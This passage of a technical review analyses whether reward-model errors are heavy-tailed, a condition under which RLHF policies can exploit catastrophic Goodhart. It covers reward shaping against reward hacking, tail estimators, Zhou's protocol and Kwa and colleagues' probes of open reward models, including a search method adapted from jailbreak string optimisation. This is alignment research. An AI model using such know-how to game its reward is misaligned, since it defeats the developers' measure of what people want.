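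These constants can create a heavy tail that a policy cannot exploit, since it does not choose its prompts. If the scores for each prompt are normally distributed but the constants follow a power law across prompts, the pooled scores are heavy-tailed even though no response scores unusually far above the other responses to the same prompt. The tail that matters for choosing a response is therefore the tail within a prompt, or the tail after subtracting a suitable reference score for each prompt.

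The unit of reward is a convention too, set by the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) uses this function with a latent reward between 0 and 1. The largest possible gap between two responses' rewards is then 1, so annotators could never prefer one response to the other more than 73% of the time. A preference of 99% requires a gap of 4.6, and 99.9% requires 6.9. A bound can therefore be a strong claim about how much people agree, even if it looks like harmless rescaling.

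Another formula for the same preferences would give different units, which can turn a heavy tail into a light one. Thurstone's model, an older alternative, uses the cumulative normal distribution. With its usual scaling, a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.3 and a 99.9% preference to 3.1. A large logistic gap g corresponds to a gap z of roughly √(2g) in Thurstone's model. So if gaps from a fixed reference response have the heavy tail exp(−√g) on the logistic scale, they have the light tail exp(−z/√2) on the normal one.

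Training can also make the gaps between scores excessively large. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this as a common failure of Bradley–Terry models, whose predicted preferences approach certainty as the gaps grow. Once a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score raises the probability it assigns to the annotators' choices, so the data alone do not limit the gaps.

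More generally, an increasing function can change the tail without changing the ranking:

- The exponential of a normal variable is lognormal, which is heavy-tailed.
- The logarithm of a variable with the tail t⁻³ has the tail exp(−3t), which is light.
- A sigmoid, such as 1/(1 + exp(−t)), turns any variable into a bounded one.

For some purposes, only the ranking of responses matters. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only preserve the order of the true rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with a calibrated one that depends only on how the response ranks among the base policy's responses to the prompt. If the original scores have a continuous distribution, the calibrated scores are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever tail the original scores had.

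These changes don't affect best-of-N, because the response with the highest score stays the same, but they do affect training with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy weights each response by exp(U/β). If we replace a normally distributed score with its exponential, the best attainable value of the objective goes from finite to infinite for every β, even though the reward model still ranks every pair of responses the same way.

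Wang and colleagues give an example with less extreme numbers, in which annotators prefer response A to a good reference response 99% of the time and response B 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of B against A by about 10, although a person might hardly notice the difference between the two responses. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, the odds rise by only 1%. They conclude that Bradley–Terry scores are not automatically utilities.

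The theorems concern average utility, so utility needs a scale on which averages are meaningful. If a disaster is worth −1,000 and an ordinary response 0, a 1% risk of the disaster should be exactly as bad as a certain loss of 10. Comparisons of single responses cannot establish such a scale, because they show how often people prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. For example, if annotators preferred a correct date to a wrong one 99% of the time, and a safe dose to a lethal one equally often, the Bradley–Terry model would put both pairs 4.6 units apart.

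Whether utility is bounded is partly a question about values. Suppose an investor's final wealth cannot fall below zero but has a power-law upper tail. If she values each extra pound equally, her utility has a lower limit and a heavy upper tail. If she instead values wealth by its logarithm, the same outcomes with the same probabilities give her utility a light upper tail and no lower limit.

### Bounding the reward on purpose

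Developers can choose a bounded reward for training whether or not utility is bounded. Kwa and colleagues note that converting a heavy-tailed reward into a light-tailed or bounded one can prevent catastrophic Goodhart. This conversion can be harmless if the original reward was not the actual goal. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, for instance, researchers commonly clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1.

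If the true reward is heavy-tailed, however, clipping can introduce another error. The stock-trading agent, for example, would ignore huge gains as well as huge losses. The clipped reward would be easier to optimise safely in the narrow sense of the theorems, but it would no longer represent what the investor wanted.

Where the developer puts the bound also matters. Suppose the training objective applies a sigmoid to the average score and then subtracts a KL penalty. Individual scores can still be heavy-tailed, so a policy can reach a huge average score with almost no divergence from the base policy. Once the sigmoid is nearly at its maximum, only a smaller penalty can improve the objective much, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that all near-optimal policies have about the same utility as the base policy. Applying the sigmoid to each score before averaging prevents this because it limits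 the reward any single response can contribute.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several ways of limiting the reward. Their own method subtracts a reference response's score from the new response's score and applies a sigmoid, which gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response would beat the reference. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, with PPO, and another language model compared its responses with those from before this training. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

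| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a reference | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference | 70.8% |

Clipping failed even though it limits the reward at every step. This may be because the limits depend on the running mean, so they rise as the policy reaches higher scores. In a separate test, fixed ceilings on the score reduced reward hacking, and lower ceilings worked better.

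The log-sigmoid, which Wang and colleagues proposed, never exceeds zero, but far below the reference it falls almost in proportion to the score. This removes the incentive to chase extremely high scores while keeping a strong penalty for very low ones. It would suit a task with a best possible answer but no worst one, provided the reward model gives disastrous answers low scores.

We cannot tell from the win rates whether keeping the lower tail is worthwhile, because a slightly worse response and a disaster each count as one loss. The sigmoid's success also does not show that utility is bounded. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the sigmoid's effect on the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future reward and that learns poorly from very large rewards. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic.

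### Why every real score has a limit

A real reward model's score is bounded even without clipping, because the number of possible inputs is finite. In many open models, the architecture also gives an explicit bound.

Just before the score, such a model represents the text as a vector of d numbers, the final hidden state. RMS normalisation divides this vector by the root mean square of its entries, so the squares of the new entries nᵢ add up to at most d. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain gᵢ. Finally, a linear layer multiplies each result by a weight wᵢ and adds them up:

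U = Σ wᵢ gᵢ nᵢ, with Σ nᵢ² ≤ d

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|U| ≤ √d · √(Σ (wᵢ gᵢ)²)

The second factor is the length of the weight vector after multiplication by the gains. If the layer also adds a constant, the limits shift by that amount. For a hidden state of width 4,096 in which every product wᵢgᵢ has size 0.02, the bound is about 82.

Anyone with the model's weights can compute this bound without running the model, and it holds for every prompt and response. It may be far above any score the model can produce, because only a hidden state exactly proportional to the gain-weighted weights would reach it. A model with different final layers would need its own calculation.

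A bounded score can be heavy-tailed only over the range it can reach, which limits how hard catastrophic Goodhart can be to detect. Suppose the base policy's mean score is zero and no score exceeds 82. To raise the mean by 15 through extreme responses alone, a policy would have to produce them at least 18% of the time. In the earlier example with scores above a million, one response in 100,000 was enough. Someone reading a few dozen outputs would very probably notice the extreme responses at the first rate but not at the second.

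### A bound can be too wide to help

To use a bound on utility, we have to express it in the same units as the score. This is hard even when answers are simply right or wrong, because someone must decide how many units separate the two. If annotators prefer correct answers to incorrect ones 99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts them 4.6 units apart, which may be as wide as the range containing most of the observed scores.

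Suppose a sample of 10,000 scores looks standard normal, so nearly all lie between −4 and 4, and utility can lie anywhere in the same range. The inequalities for bounded utility then put P(X > t) between P(U > t + 4) and P(U > t − 4). The table shows these bounds if the normal distribution holds at every score.

| Size of error t | Lowest possible P(X > t) | Highest possible P(X > t) |
|---|---|---|
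| 2 | 1 in a billion | 98% |
| 4 | 6 in 10¹⁶ | 50% |
| 6 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 2.3% |
| 8 | 2 in 10³³ | 0.003% |

An error of 4 is about as large as the highest score in the sample, yet under these bounds it could affect almost no responses or half of them. The upper bound falls below 1% only for errors above 6.3, well beyond the observed scores.

A narrower range for utility would give much tighter bounds on the probability of a large error. If utility lay between −0.4 and 0.4, the probability of an error above 2 would be between 0.8% and 5.5%. But most of the variation in the scores would then have to come from error. An accurate reward model's scores vary about as much as utility does, so the inequalities are least informative about the reward models developers most want. With utility between −4 and 4, only scores well above 4 would be clear evidence of large overestimates. For example, a response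 that scored 50 would have an error of at least 46.

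## How is a heavy tail told from a light one in a sample?

Every inference from the tail of the score to the tail of the error starts with a claim that the score's upper tail is heavy or light. That claim is hard to establish because the definitions describe what happens as t grows without limit, while a sample stops at its highest score. Statisticians therefore extrapolate from the spacing of the largest observations, usually with quantile plots, the Hill estimator and the generalised Pareto fit. Kwa and colleagues used quantile plots and the Hill estimator on the open reward models Starling and Pythia.

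The examples below use known distributions and give the calculated value each tool would return from a very large sample. Values from a real sample would also include random noise.

### Quantile plots

A quantile plot graphs the sorted scores against the values a reference distribution would have at the same ranks. If the scores follow the reference distribution, the points lie on a straight line. Adding a constant to every score shifts the line, and changing the unit changes its slope, but the line stays straight. This suits reward scores, whose zero and unit are arbitrary.

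An upward bend at the right-hand end of a normal Q-Q plot means that the highest scores are more spread out than they would be under a normal distribution. This is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because data from an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, also produce an upward bend.

A plot with an exponential reference is closer to the definition. It plots the k-th highest of N scores against log(N/k). A light-tailed sample gives a line that is straight or bends downwards. Under a heavy tail, the slope of the line grows without limit. The table gives the slope at three points for four distributions.

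| Distribution | Slope at the top 10% | Slope at the top 1% | Slope at the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power law t⁻³ | 0.72 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Standard lognormal | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The differences are clear in the table but harder to see in data. A sample of 10,000 scores has only ten points in its top 0.1%. If the scores are exponential with mean 1, the height of the last point varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so one stray point at the end of the line is weak evidence about the tail.

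The slope is the reciprocal of the hazard rate, which is the probability density at a value divided by the probability of exceeding it. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) gives a formal test based on this rate, in which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the rate falls as the value increases. The number of observations needed depends on how quickly the rate falls and how much of the probability lies in the region where it falls, so a heavy tail that is nearly exponential is the hardest to detect.

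### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator turns the largest observations into a number. Sort the scores from highest to lowest as x₁, x₂ and so on, and choose how many of them, k, to treat as the tail. The estimate of the tail index is

ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(xᵢ / xₖ₊₁), summed over the k highest scores

The formula suits power laws because, if P(X > t) = t^(−1/ξ), then log X has an exponential distribution with mean ξ. When an exponential variable exceeds a threshold, the average excess equals the variable's mean, whatever the threshold. The mean of log(xᵢ / xₖ₊₁) therefore estimates ξ. For an exact power law, the standard error is ξ/√k.

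Real data follow a power law only in the tail, if at all. Analysts therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it stays level. Rácz, Ruppert and Filip (2020), in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes*, recommend plotting k on a logarithmic scale, which gives more room to the largest observations.

A positive Hill estimate is not evidence of a heavy tail, because no ratio in the sum is below 1 and the estimate is therefore positive for every distribution. For a standard normal sample, the scores above 2 make up the top 2.3%, and the Hill estimate from them is about 0.16. An analyst who expected light tails to give zero would mistake this for a power law with exponent 6. A better clue is that the estimate keeps falling farther into the tail, reaching 0.08 at the top 0.1%. Rácz and colleagues suggest considering other models whenever the estimate is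 below 0.3. That rule would flag the normal distribution but miss a standard lognormal, which gives 0.37 at the top 2.3%, more than the 0.33 of the power law t⁻³.

The second trap matters more for reward models. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (2009) points out that multiplying all the data by a constant leaves the estimate unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. Adding 5 to every score in the normal sample lowers the estimate from 0.16 to 0.05, and subtracting 1 raises it to 0.29. The constant added to a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the same model could give any of these estimates.

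Shifts also distort the estimate when the tail is a power law. Adding 5 to scores with the tail t⁻³ lowers the estimate at the top 2.3% from 0.33 to 0.17, almost the same as for the unshifted normal sample. The distortion fades slowly as the threshold rises. The estimate gets back above 0.30 only if the analyst uses no more than the top one in 40,000 scores.

If the threshold score is zero or negative, the formula fails. Some estimators are unaffected by shifts, but the same paper notes that one of them, the Fraga Alves estimator, converges slowly.

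### Fitting the exceedances

The generalised Pareto fit avoids the problem with shifts. The analyst picks a high threshold, keeps the scores above it and subtracts the threshold from each. A two-parameter distribution is then fitted to these exceedances, usually by maximum likelihood:

P(exceedance > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at σ/|ξ|. For a wide class of distributions, the exceedances approach this form as the threshold rises, which justifies the method.

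The Pareto fit uses only the scores' distances above the threshold, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the estimated index. Unlike a Hill estimate, this index can also be zero or negative. The table compares the two methods, with Hill estimates from the top 2.3% of scores and Pareto fits to the top 5%. To keep the calculation simple, the fits match the mean and variance of the distances above the threshold instead of maximising the likelihood.

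| Distribution of the scores | Tail | True index | Hill estimate | Fitted Pareto index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | Light | 0 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Standard normal plus 5 | Light | 0 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Student t, 30 degrees of freedom | Heavy | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| Lognormal, log has standard deviation 0.35 | Heavy | 0 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Lognormal, log has standard deviation 1 | Heavy | 0 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
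| Power law t⁻³ | Heavy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Power law t⁻³ plus 5 | Heavy | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The Pareto fit recovers the index of the power law exactly, with or without the shift. For the normal distribution it gives −0.13 instead of zero, because normal data approach the limiting form slowly and the top 5% is not far enough out for it to hold. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reports the same problem for the maximum of several normal draws, where the extreme-value approximation is still off by about 3–4% at 32 draws.

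The Student t distribution is bell-shaped with a power-law tail. With 30 degrees of freedom, it is heavy-tailed because P(X > t) eventually falls like t⁻³⁰, but this decay appears only at values far beyond the top 5%. Its fitted index is negative, which normally indicates a finite maximum.

Noise makes the two distributions harder still to tell apart. With n independent exceedances, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about

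(1 + ξ) / √n

A sample of 16,000 scores with a threshold at the 95th percentile leaves 800 exceedances, so the standard error near ξ = 0 is about 0.035. The true indices of the normal and the Student t differ by 0.033, and their fitted indices by about 0.05, so a single sample of this size can't reliably separate the two distributions. Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile would bring the fit closer to its limiting form, but would leave only 160 exceedances and raise the standard error to 0.08.

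Even these standard errors may be too small for reward scores. The formula assumes independent observations, but if a few prompts supply most of the high scores, the sample contains less information than the number of exceedances suggests.

### An index of zero can hide a heavy tail

Even if an analyst had enough data to establish that the index is exactly zero, the tail could still be heavy. Every distribution with a positive index is heavy-tailed, and every one with a negative index has a finite maximum and is light-tailed. But the distributions with index zero include the normal and the exponential, which are light-tailed, and the lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) describes the zero-index class as having "light or sub-exponential tails", and sub-exponential tails are a kind of heavy tail.

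Papers also define "light-tailed" differently, though they agree on the mathematics. Rodionov (2022), in *On discrimination between classes of distribution tails*, calls the whole zero-index class light-tailed, while Rácz and colleagues list the lognormal as heavy-tailed with index zero. The second usage is the one that matters for the catastrophic Goodhart theorems, so a report that a reward model's scores are "light-tailed" because their index is zero would not settle whether they are heavy-tailed in the sense relevant to those theorems.

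In the table above, for example, the Pareto fit to the top 5% of a lognormal score gives an index of 0.00 when the logarithm of the score has a standard deviation of 0.35. An exponential score would give the same index, although only the lognormal is heavy-tailed.

A mean excess plot shows more directly whether a tail is heavy or light. It plots the average amount by which scores above a threshold exceed it, as the threshold rises. The average stays level for an exponential distribution, falls for a normal one and rises for a lognormal or a power law. *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) drew such plots for 10,000 values from a standard lognormal and found that they tend to slope upwards, as they would for a power law. The paper treats this as a reason for caution because it aims to identify the index. For someone worried about catastrophic Goodhart, though, the upward slope is a correct warning,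 because a lognormal is also heavy-tailed.

There is little research on telling zero-index distributions apart, according to Rodionov (2023), in *Location- and scale-free procedures for distinguishing between distribution tail models*. His own procedure picks a separating distribution, with a tail between the two classes of interest, and compares the highest scores with it. One of his examples uses the exponential distribution as the separator, which puts the boundary where the definition of a heavy tail does. In that case his statistic simplifies to

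R = log 2 · (mean of the k highest scores − xₖ₊₁) / (xₖ₊₁ − x₂ₖ₊₁)

The numerator measures how far the top k scores extend above the threshold, and the denominator measures the gap between that threshold and a lower one. Adding a constant to every score or changing the unit doesn't change the ratio R. For a large sample from an exponential distribution, R is close to 1, with a standard error of about 1.43/√k. A value clearly above 1 suggests a heavy tail.

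With 16,000 scores and k = 400, the standard error is 0.07. R would be about 0.83 for a normal distribution and 1.45 for a standard lognormal, so we could use it to tell both from the exponential. But R would be about 0.88 for the Student t with 30 degrees of freedom and 1.00 for the narrower lognormal, so we could not use it to detect that either tail is heavy.

In simulations with 2,500 observations, Rodionov used a different separator to distinguish tails like the normal's and exponential's from tails like the lognormal's. His procedure kept false alarms at or below about 5% for all six distributions in the first group. Three competing procedures gave many more false alarms after he shifted exponential data down by 1.5. However, his first group includes the tail exp(−√t), which is heavy by the definition used here, so assigning a sample to that group would not establish that its tail is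 light.

Choosing k is still a matter of judgement. Rodionov calls it an open problem for tests of this kind and recommends drawing no conclusion if the statistic keeps crossing the critical value as k changes.

### Zhou's protocol

With so many choices to make, an analyst can easily find a striking tail by accident. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, proposes a protocol to prevent this. It addresses whether the tail index can still distinguish two language models whose outputs look equally bad both on average and in the worst tenth, as measured by the mean of all severity scores above the 90th percentile.

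A pair of models must pass five gates:

1. **Equal means.** The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean severity lies entirely within a fixed tolerance, which is 0.10 on the scale Zhou finally used.
2. **Equal worst tenths.** The same holds for the difference in the mean of the worst tenth, with a tolerance of 0.20.
3. **Enough data.** Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. **A good fit.** An Anderson–Darling test, which compares the data with the fitted curve and gives extra weight to the tails, does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution at the 5% level.
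5. **A stable estimate.** Moving the threshold up or down by two percentage points changes each model's estimated index by less than 0.05.

The first two gates require positive evidence that the models are similar. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small sample can miss a real one. A pair that passes all five gates counts as different in tail shape only if the 95% confidence intervals for the two indices do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

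To decide how much data to collect, Zhou starts from the standard error above. Detecting a difference d between two indices requires at least

n ≥ 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · (1 + ξ)² / d²

exceedances per model, where ξ is the average of the two indices. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Near ξ = 0 the requirement is then about 15.7/d².

| Difference to detect | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model, threshold at 95% |
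|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

By the same formula, detecting the difference of 0.033 in tail index between a normal distribution and a Student t with 30 degrees of freedom would take about 14,000 exceedances from each, or 280,000 scores from each when the top 5% are used. The calculation also assumes a threshold high enough for the fits to centre on the true indices, and the top 5% threshold is too low for that.

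The formula gives a minimum, because Zhou's rule for declaring a difference is stricter than the test it is based on. Zhou checked the rule on artificial data with known indices. When there was no true difference, at most 4% of pairs passed. Pairs with a true difference of 0.15 passed 90% of the time with 1,500 exceedances per model, but pairs with a true difference of 0.10 passed only about 46% of the time. The rule requires an estimated difference of at least 0.10, and when the true difference is 0.10, around half the estimates fall below that by chance.

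### Three results that did not survive

Zhou applied the protocol to four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead to offensive continuations. A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each completion was toxic, and Zhou used that probability as the completion's severity.

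The first misleading result came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts. When Zhou added random noise to the internal representation of the input in one model, Qwen2.5-3B, the estimated index rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The difference of 0.28 was nearly three times the required minimum, and the Pareto distribution passed the test of fit in every condition. But each condition had only 100 exceedances, far too few to pass the third gate. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot's imprecision could have been predicted from the standard-error formula, which gives about 0.26 for a difference between indices around 0.8 with 100 exceedances each.

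The second concerned the scale of the scores. When Zhou measured severity as a probability and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four models had indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. The test of fit rejected the Pareto distribution for three of the four. Zhou then converted each probability s to a logit, log(s/(1 − s)), and moved the threshold to the 99th percentile. All four fits passed the test, and the indices were between −0.18 and 0.

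Zhou concludes that the true tails are light and that the ceiling on probabilities produced the high indices. The first set of fits was certainly unreliable, but the ceiling doesn't fully explain the high indices. Zhou proves that when scores pile up at a ceiling, the fitted index moves towards −1, which is the opposite direction from 0.9 or 1.2. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, the index did reach −1.01 at the 99th percentile.

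The change of scale could account for much of the drop. Most completions had toxicity probabilities well below 1%, and for small probabilities the logit is nearly the same as the logarithm. Taking the logarithm of a power law gives an exponential distribution, so even a power law among the small probabilities would have an index near zero after the conversion. Both scales describe the same completions, and neither is automatically the true one. Raw reward scores have no ceiling at 1, and Zhou notes that the measurements by Kwa and colleagues avoid this problem.

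The third false lead depended on the threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at the 95th, 96th, 97th, 98th and 99th percentiles. At the 97th, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates, and their estimates differed by 0.139, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. No pair passed at any other threshold. The pair failed the fifth gate because Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 when the threshold moved by two points. Over a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168, larger than the difference between the models.

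In the final comparison, at the 99th percentile, none of the six pairs showed a difference in tail shape. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough to pass the first two gates, and their indices differed by 0.095 with overlapping intervals. This is weak evidence that the tails are alike, because one per cent of 30,000 prompts gives only 300 exceedances, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.08. The stability gate also cannot be applied there as written, because it needs a threshold two percentile points above the 99th, which does not exist.

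### What the protocol can do for reward models

Zhou tested two kinds of severity score, neither from a reward model. The second was based on how low a probability Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models, assigned to each completion, including its own. Although these scores have no upper limit, the Pareto distribution failed the test of fit for every model at all three thresholds. The highest-scoring completions included computer code, website boilerplate and stray end markers. A single smooth curve may not fit a tail that mixes such different kinds of text, and the same problem could arise with a reward model's scores for varied responses.

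The protocol has also never confirmed a true difference in real data. It rejected several false differences and accepted known ones in artificial data, but the artificial data followed the Pareto distribution exactly, so it contained no problems for the checks of fit and threshold to detect. Zhou acknowledges this and leaves a positive example to future work.

The first two gates don't apply to a single reward model, since there is no second model to match. The other three still require an analyst to collect enough exceedances, check the fit and vary the threshold. But scores could pass all three with an index of zero and still be lognormal, so the analyst would also need the exponential plot or a test like Rodionov's.

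### A different kind of heavy tail in Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues, whose Best-of-Tails method adjusts how cautiously it selects a response, also use a Hill estimator, but they apply it to the gap between a score and the maximum, which is 1 on their rescaled scores. With r₁ as the highest score in the sample, r₂ as the next and so on, the estimate is

κ̂ = (1/K) · Σ log((1 − rₖ₊₁) / (1 − rᵢ)), summed over the K highest scores, with k = K

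The underlying assumption is that the probability that a response scores within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ = 0.1, only one response in ten billion scores within 0.1 of the maximum. If κ = 1, the scores are uniform and 10% of responses come that close, and if κ = 10, 79% do. Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large.

A distribution that satisfies the assumption in Best-of-Tails has tail index ξ = −κ, so a "heavier" tail in that paper has a more negative index. This is the opposite direction from a heavy tail in the sense of the theorems. A large κ̂ is therefore not evidence of the kind of tail that makes catastrophic Goodhart possible.

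The estimate also depends on the assumed ceiling. Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so that κ = 1, but the analyst sets the maximum at 1.2. The top 3% of scores then give an estimate of about 0.07. In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues used 0.1 as the pivot between bold and cautious selection, so this error alone would move the prompt across the pivot. The Hill estimator's sensitivity to shifts is again the cause, because moving the ceiling adds a constant to every score's distance from it.

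In that experiment, they estimated κ separately for 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, with 1,024 responses to each. The estimates varied widely, with few responses near the ceiling for some prompts and many for others. They set K to the square root of the sample size, which is 32 here, so the standard error is about 18% of κ. They warn that estimates become noisy with fewer than 50 responses, because K is then at most seven.

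Pooling scores across prompts can hide this variation, even with a different estimator, because prompts with very different tail shapes can combine into one smooth tail. Measuring each prompt separately avoids this but leaves few scores per prompt. If 16,000 scores were split equally among 500 prompts, each prompt would have 32, with one or two above the 95th percentile.

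## What have probes of open reward models found?

Kwa and colleagues seem to have been the first to examine reward models' scores for signs of heavy-tailed error. They tested two open models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The smaller, from the OpenAssistant project, builds on Pythia 1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The larger is Starling 7B-alpha, from researchers at Berkeley. Kwa's team sampled scores from both models, then searched for text that would maximize Starling's score.

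### Three samples of scores

| Text | Reward model | Sample size | Reading in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 uniformly random tokens | Pythia | 30,000 | Approximately normal |
| 1,024 uniformly random tokens | Starling | 30,000 | Ambiguous |
| Up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat | Starling | 16,000 | Approximately normal, with a left skew |

The sequences in the first two samples are gibberish because their tokens were drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Pythia's scores for these sequences looked approximately normal on a histogram and a normal Q-Q plot.

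Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. The histogram had one peak and a slight right skew, and the normal Q-Q plot showed a tail heavier than a normal distribution's, but not necessarily a heavy one. An exponential Q-Q plot of the upper half of the scores was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. It also had an outlier, which the researchers thought could indicate a heavy tail, though a single point is weak evidence.

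The Hill estimate for this sample was about 0.20 at the higher values and fluctuated at the lower ones. Taken literally, 0.20 means a power law with exponent 5, which is heavy-tailed, but the paper calls the estimate consistent with a light tail. That reading is defensible because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Normally distributed scores would also give about 0.20 at the top 1% if the zero were 0.9 standard deviations above their mean. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether the tail is heavy or light.

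The paper identifies the model that scored these sequences as Llama 7B-chat in the description of the method, but as Starling in the figure and the discussion of results. Starling is almost certainly right, because Llama 7B-chat produces text, not scores.

Llama 2 7B-chat generated the third sample. Each sequence started with five random tokens, and the model drew the rest from its own unmodified probabilities (temperature 1). This sample is the most relevant to the theorems, which concern the tail of the scores under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues consider a chat model a more reasonable base policy than random tokens, and conclude that Starling is more likely to be light-tailed for the purposes of their theory.

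Two of the plots support this conclusion to different degrees. The Hill estimate never settled at a stable value, which the paper takes as no evidence of a heavy tail. A stable value would have pointed to a power law, but a lognormal is also heavy-tailed and its Hill estimate doesn't settle either. The exponential plot is better evidence because it bent downwards, a sign of a light tail. But the top 0.1% contains only 16 of the 16,000 scores, so the plot shows very little about that part of the tail.

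The left skew means that unusually low scores were further from the centre than unusually high ones. Low scores matter for inferring the tail of the error, even though they don't lead to catastrophic Goodhart. The result linking a heavy-tailed error to a heavy lower tail of utility requires both tails of the score to be light, and the Hill and exponential plots cover only the upper tail.

### Searching for high scores

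A random sample of 16,000 outputs will probably miss anything much rarer than one in 16,000, while the policies in the theorems can exploit outputs rarer than one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for high-scoring sequences.

The team adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to find strings of tokens that make a chat model ignore its safety training. The method starts with a sequence of tokens and uses the gradient of an objective, here the reward model's score, to estimate which token replacements would raise it most. It tries some of those replacements, keeps the best result and repeats. The team used a faster variant called Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, with sequences of 133 tokens and 1,000 iterations.

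A high-scoring sequence shows that the tail is heavy only if the base policy is likely enough to produce it. If a search finds a sequence with score s that the base policy produces with probability q, then P(U ≥ s) is at least q. If the score had the light tail P(U ≥ t) = exp(−t), outputs scoring 1,340 or more would have a combined probability of exp(−1,340), so a sequence with a log-probability of −1,340 would have to score more than 1,340 to show that the tail is heavier than that.

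The best sequence scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama 2 7B-chat, which is about 10 nats per token, or an average probability of about one in 24,000 for each token. A policy that chose uniformly from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give any sequence of this length a log-probability of about −1,380, so the sequence's tokens are, on average, only slightly more likely under the chat model than under random choice.

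The paper works out what a policy would gain from using it. Suppose the policy outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its KL divergence is then approximately

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

and its mean score rises by 1% of the gap between 2.2377 and the base policy's mean. The paper gives the rise as 0.02571, which is correct if the base mean is −0.3329. However, it prints the calculation as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which equals only 0.019. It also prints the log-probability in the divergence formula with the wrong sign, although the stated result of 13.35 is right. Neither slip affects the conclusion, because a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 is tiny for that much divergence.

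For comparison, a policy could use the same 13.35 nats to output only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the base policy's responses, since log(630,000) is about 13.35. If the scores were normally distributed that far out, those responses would score about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean on average. Their average would be higher than the 1% policy's unless the standard deviation of the scores was below about 0.005.

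To be dangerous, this sequence would need a far higher score than any the search found. In the earlier power-law example, a policy raised its mean score by 15 with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. This sequence has a log-probability of −1,340, so a policy with the same divergence could use it only about once in 8,900 responses. To raise the mean by 15, the sequence would need a score of around 130,000.

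### What Kwa and colleagues concluded

The paper's most careful summary is in its introduction, which says that the scores of open models appear light-tailed and that this "does not imply light-tailed errors but suggests it". The wording is slightly stronger in the experiments section, which calls a light-tailed score "a strong indication" that the error is light-tailed, and in the abstract, which describes the measurements as consistent with light-tailed error. All three statements are about open reward models in general, although the evidence comes from two of them.

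Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search every sequence, so they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart in some situations. They add that better optimisation methods might find heavy-tailed scores in open reward models. Failing to find a heavy tail is weaker evidence than finding one would have been, because a single reasonably probable sequence with a very high score could have shown that the tail was heavy.

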